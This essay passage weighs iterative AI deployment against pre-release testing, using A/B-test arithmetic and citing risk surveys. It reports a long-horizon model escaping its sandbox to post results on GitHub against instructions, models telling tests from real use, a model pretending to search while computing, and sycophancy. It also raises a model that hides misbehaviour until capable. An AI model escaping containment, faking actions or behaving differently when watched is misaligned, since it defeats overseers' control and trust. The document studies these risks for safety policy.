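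Continuous progress can still be fast, and releases may make it faster. ChatGPT's launch set off a "code red" at Google within weeks, and OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment. Releasing early makes each jump smaller but may bring the next one sooner, so it may not give society more time.

OpenAI's best recent evidence for learning from use is in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company had built a model that could work alone for very long periods. During one experiment, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour. The company suspended access, turned the failures into new tests,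 added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of a model's actions, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor.

This is a convincing example of a fault that testers had not foreseen. But it appeared in a small, closely watched trial inside the company, so it supports trying a model on a few people first more than it supports releasing it to hundreds of millions.

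### What a delay costs users

Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, gave everyday examples of what people gain from AI, such as help with a medical bill, a small business or the care of an ageing parent. People lose some of that help when a release is delayed. The loss is usually limited to the new model's improvements over the previous one, which people can keep using while they wait.

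Delaying a release can matter a great deal when the new model is safer than the old one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI estimated that its recent safeguards and updated model had cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. Another week of testing would have left about that many people with the worse version for another week.

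A company can make this argument only after testing the new model enough to know that it is safer. GPT-5.6 did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's difficult self-harm test, so delaying its release might have protected the same people.

### Would anyone notice the harm?

Release can replace testing only if any harm appears soon and someone notices it. The company must also be able to undo the release, and the harm done before then must be tolerable.

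In April 2025, users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes software that sorts large numbers of social media posts to spot new kinds of harm sooner than incident databases do. But the software can find a case only after someone posts about it publicly, and the people worst affected may never do that.

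The company can look at the conversations directly. One might expect mental health crises to be too rare for an A/B test to detect a change, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise. Suppose a new version would raise the share of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania from OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% to 0.10%. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally safe. The number of users needed in each group is:

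*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*p*₁ is 0.0007, *p*₂ is 0.0010, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The result is about 148,000 users per group. In groups of that size, about 104 users of the old version and 148 users of the new one would show signs. The two groups together make up less than 0.04% of 800 million users.

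Detection is less reliable in practice. OpenAI compared it to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The table shows how much these errors matter and what happens when the harm is much rarer.

| What the A/B test has to detect | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| A rise from 0.07% to 0.10%, with every case detected | 148,000 |
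| The same rise, if the detector misses half the cases | 296,000 |
| The same rise, if the detector also flags 0.07% of users by mistake | 270,000 |
| A rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million | 24 million |
| A rise from 1 in 100 million to 2 in 100 million | 2.4 billion |

ChatGPT therefore has more than enough users to reveal a change in the rate of crises like these, even with a poor detector. But someone has to choose to measure that rate, and OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 measured approval and patterns of use instead. Clinicians would also need to read a sample of the conversations, because a friendlier version might lead people to disclose more symptoms without making anyone ill.

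The same figures show why it is better to measure before a full launch. The new version would add about 44 people with signs of a crisis in the trial, but about 240,000 in a given week if the company released it to 800 million weekly users.

Outsiders have much weaker evidence. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a Stanford count of documented AI incidents that rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. But *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that such counts can rise because AI is more widely used, even if it is no more harmful, and that people may treat missing data as a sign that no harm occurred. Companies could publish better figures, but they choose which ones to release. Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, is quoted in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* as saying that AI companies are "more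 inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company".

### Harm that takes months

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of mental health harm. Among the 64 that stated how long the person had used a chatbot, the median was 12 months. The harm may have begun much earlier than that, and these reports cannot show that chatbots caused it. About a third of the people had a history of mental illness, but in 45% of cases the report suggested a new illness.

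If harm builds up over months, a short A/B test measures only the beginning of it. Suppose the rise from 0.07% to 0.10% happens evenly over six months. After two weeks it would be only a thirteenth of its final size, and the test would need about 21 million users in each group to detect it, so it would be much easier to run the test for longer than to find that many users.

Harms that appear slowly are harder to trace after release when the company keeps changing the model. GPT-5.1 was OpenAI's latest version for only a month, which is too short to trace a harm that takes six months to appear. A company could keep a small random group of users on an older version for comparison, although they would miss any improvements.

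Williams and Scurrell argue that tests with a fixed set of questions cannot detect this kind of harm before release, because it accumulates over months of use. This is a criticism of companies that rely on such tests, but it also supports OpenAI's position, because if no practical test lasts six months, companies may be able to learn about some harms only after people start using the chatbot.

Companies can turn what they learn from released chatbots into tests for later models. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals while talking to chatbots. Researchers put a new model into these long conversations, and a language model checks its replies for behaviour linked to delusions. Developers can repeat the test on every new model, but researchers could build it only after those 18 people had gone through the experience.

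Models can also learn the wrong things from use. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) points out that when a developer trains a new model on what users did with the old one, users' choices act as a hidden reward signal. That signal may work against the model's safety training. OpenAI used thumbs-up clicks as an explicit reward signal of the same kind.

### Releases that nobody can reverse

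OpenAI can withdraw a version of ChatGPT in about a day, but that doesn't undo what the model has already told people. After its long-running model posted on GitHub, OpenAI quickly closed the post, but others working on the same problem had already seen the model's method and used it. This did no harm because the method was useful, but the result could have been very different if the model had posted a password.

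The problem is much worse for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says these models come with "no undo button". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says users can remove the safeguards fairly easily, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says they can run the model where nobody monitors it. The developer may therefore never see the misuse, and could not stop it anyway. A corrected version helps only those who choose to download it, and an attacker will keep the old one.

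Some arguments still favor publishing weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits open models with significant research and commercial benefits, especially for people with fewer resources. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is supposed to protect, but it still recommends safety tests, red teaming and staged deployment as a first filter. A developer could also run the model on its own computers for several months before publishing the weights. This would reveal common faults, but not what people could do after removing the safeguards.

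Looking back in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called OpenAI's fear of releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". Years of use without a catastrophe are some evidence that the models people have been using are safe, but much weaker evidence that a more capable model would be. *Beyond the Binary* therefore goes slightly too far when it warns against taking the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety.

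### Harm too large to learn from

For urgent risks, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends prioritising a quick response if each incident is fairly localised. If the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends prioritising risk assessment before deployment and preparation to intervene afterwards. An odd tone of voice is a risk of the first kind, and help with biological weapons is one of the second. A chatbot that encourages delusions is harder to classify, because it harms people one at a time but may do so in many conversations at once.

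Developers already accept that they cannot wait for the evidence on weapons risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

Many experts think the danger is substantial. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, they thought AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, even with practical precautions. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers and between states at 16.6% without new precautions.

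The experts gave each of 24 AI risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with precautions. If the risks were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes would be at least 71% (1 − 0.95²⁴). The risks overlap, so the implied figure is lower, but it still seems high. These estimates are opinions about AI as a whole rather than any one release, and they may be too high. Even a much smaller chance would be a good reason to test for weapons risk before release.

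The nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes this reasoning further in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that outcome. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, raised a related concern about the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he thought OpenAI's statement made the company more inclined to release a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

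OpenAI has never claimed that iterative deployment works for every risk. In 2023 it said it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, and it has since said it may limit some models to trusted users. Altman wrote in April 2026 that iterative deployment was not the company's only safety strategy. By November, he and Brockman wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, as they wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

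The remaining disagreement with MIRI is largely about whether weaker models fail in the same ways as much stronger ones. If they do, each release is useful practice. But a model might misbehave only once it is capable enough to hide it, and years of experience with weaker models would not reveal that.

### When more time before release helps

More time helps most when testers know roughly what they are looking for but still have to build the test. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators with three weeks or less can use public benchmarks and basic red teaming, which mostly reveal obvious weaknesses. They usually cannot design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong, but evaluators with 20 business days or more often can. The testers who found a dangerous ability in GPT-4 only after two months may have needed that much time.

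Time does not help if nobody tests for the harm, as happened with ChatGPT's flattery and with Bing's hostility in long conversations.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) explain why conventional tests often miss what happens after release. The tests may not cover all the ways people use a model, and testers choose difficult questions that are unlike ordinary ones. Models can also recognise tests. When the researchers showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of those from real use.

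The researchers tried a method that makes testing more like release:

1. They took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and removed identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The unreleased model wrote the next reply.
4. Another model counted the replies that broke OpenAI's rules or misled the user.
5. After the release, the researchers compared these counts with what the new model did in real use.

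For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual difficult prompts. But its estimates of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. In its worst error, it predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, when the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

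The method also produces only one new reply per conversation, so it cannot show how a person changes over months of talking to the model. It cannot reliably find very rare failures either. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it, while a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily.

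Still, this kind of testing makes the choice between testing a model and learning from its release less stark, because a company can use conversations from its last release to test the next model before any customer has it. Researchers outside OpenAI can try the same thing with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, although predictions based on it were less accurate.

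### Minimum windows, staged release and monitoring

One proposal is a fixed minimum testing window, such as the 20 business days in Europe's code of practice. If every company has to wait, none loses customers to a rival that skipped the tests. But a window takes staff time and delays release. Charnock and colleagues also note that the developer may keep changing the model, so that evaluators spend the month testing something different from what customers get. A rule could restart the window after a major change, but someone would have to decide which changes are major. A minimum window would also delay safety improvements unless it made an exception for them.

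Staged release limits how many people a fault can reach. It works badly if the group is too small or if early users differ from later ones, for example if the early users are trusted professionals and the later ones include lonely teenagers. Among 10,000 users, a developer would expect only seven to show signs of psychosis or mania at OpenAI's estimated rate. A company also tends to widen access when it wants to launch rather than when it has learned enough. To avoid this, it could set the size of the group and the length of the trial in advance, using calculations like the one above. The company must then read what the trial users report, which Microsoft failed to do in India.

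Monitoring can continue after launch for as long as people use the model. Williams and Scurrell want outside organisations to combine it with simulated conversations and expert red teaming. They compare monitoring to the way regulators track a medicine's side effects after approving it. But medicines go through trials before approval, so the comparison supports monitoring in addition to testing, not instead of it. ChatGPT also changes more often than a medicine, whose formula stays the same for years.

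European law already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and the code of practice calls for monitoring after launch. However, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* finds no validated methods for such monitoring. Monitoring for distress also means searching private conversations, and some users would reasonably object to that even if the purpose is to protect them.

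Another approach is to require the developer to make a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to release. This would address Brundage's concern, because the developer would have to justify the release, rather than others having to show that it was dangerous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes it as an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so quickly.
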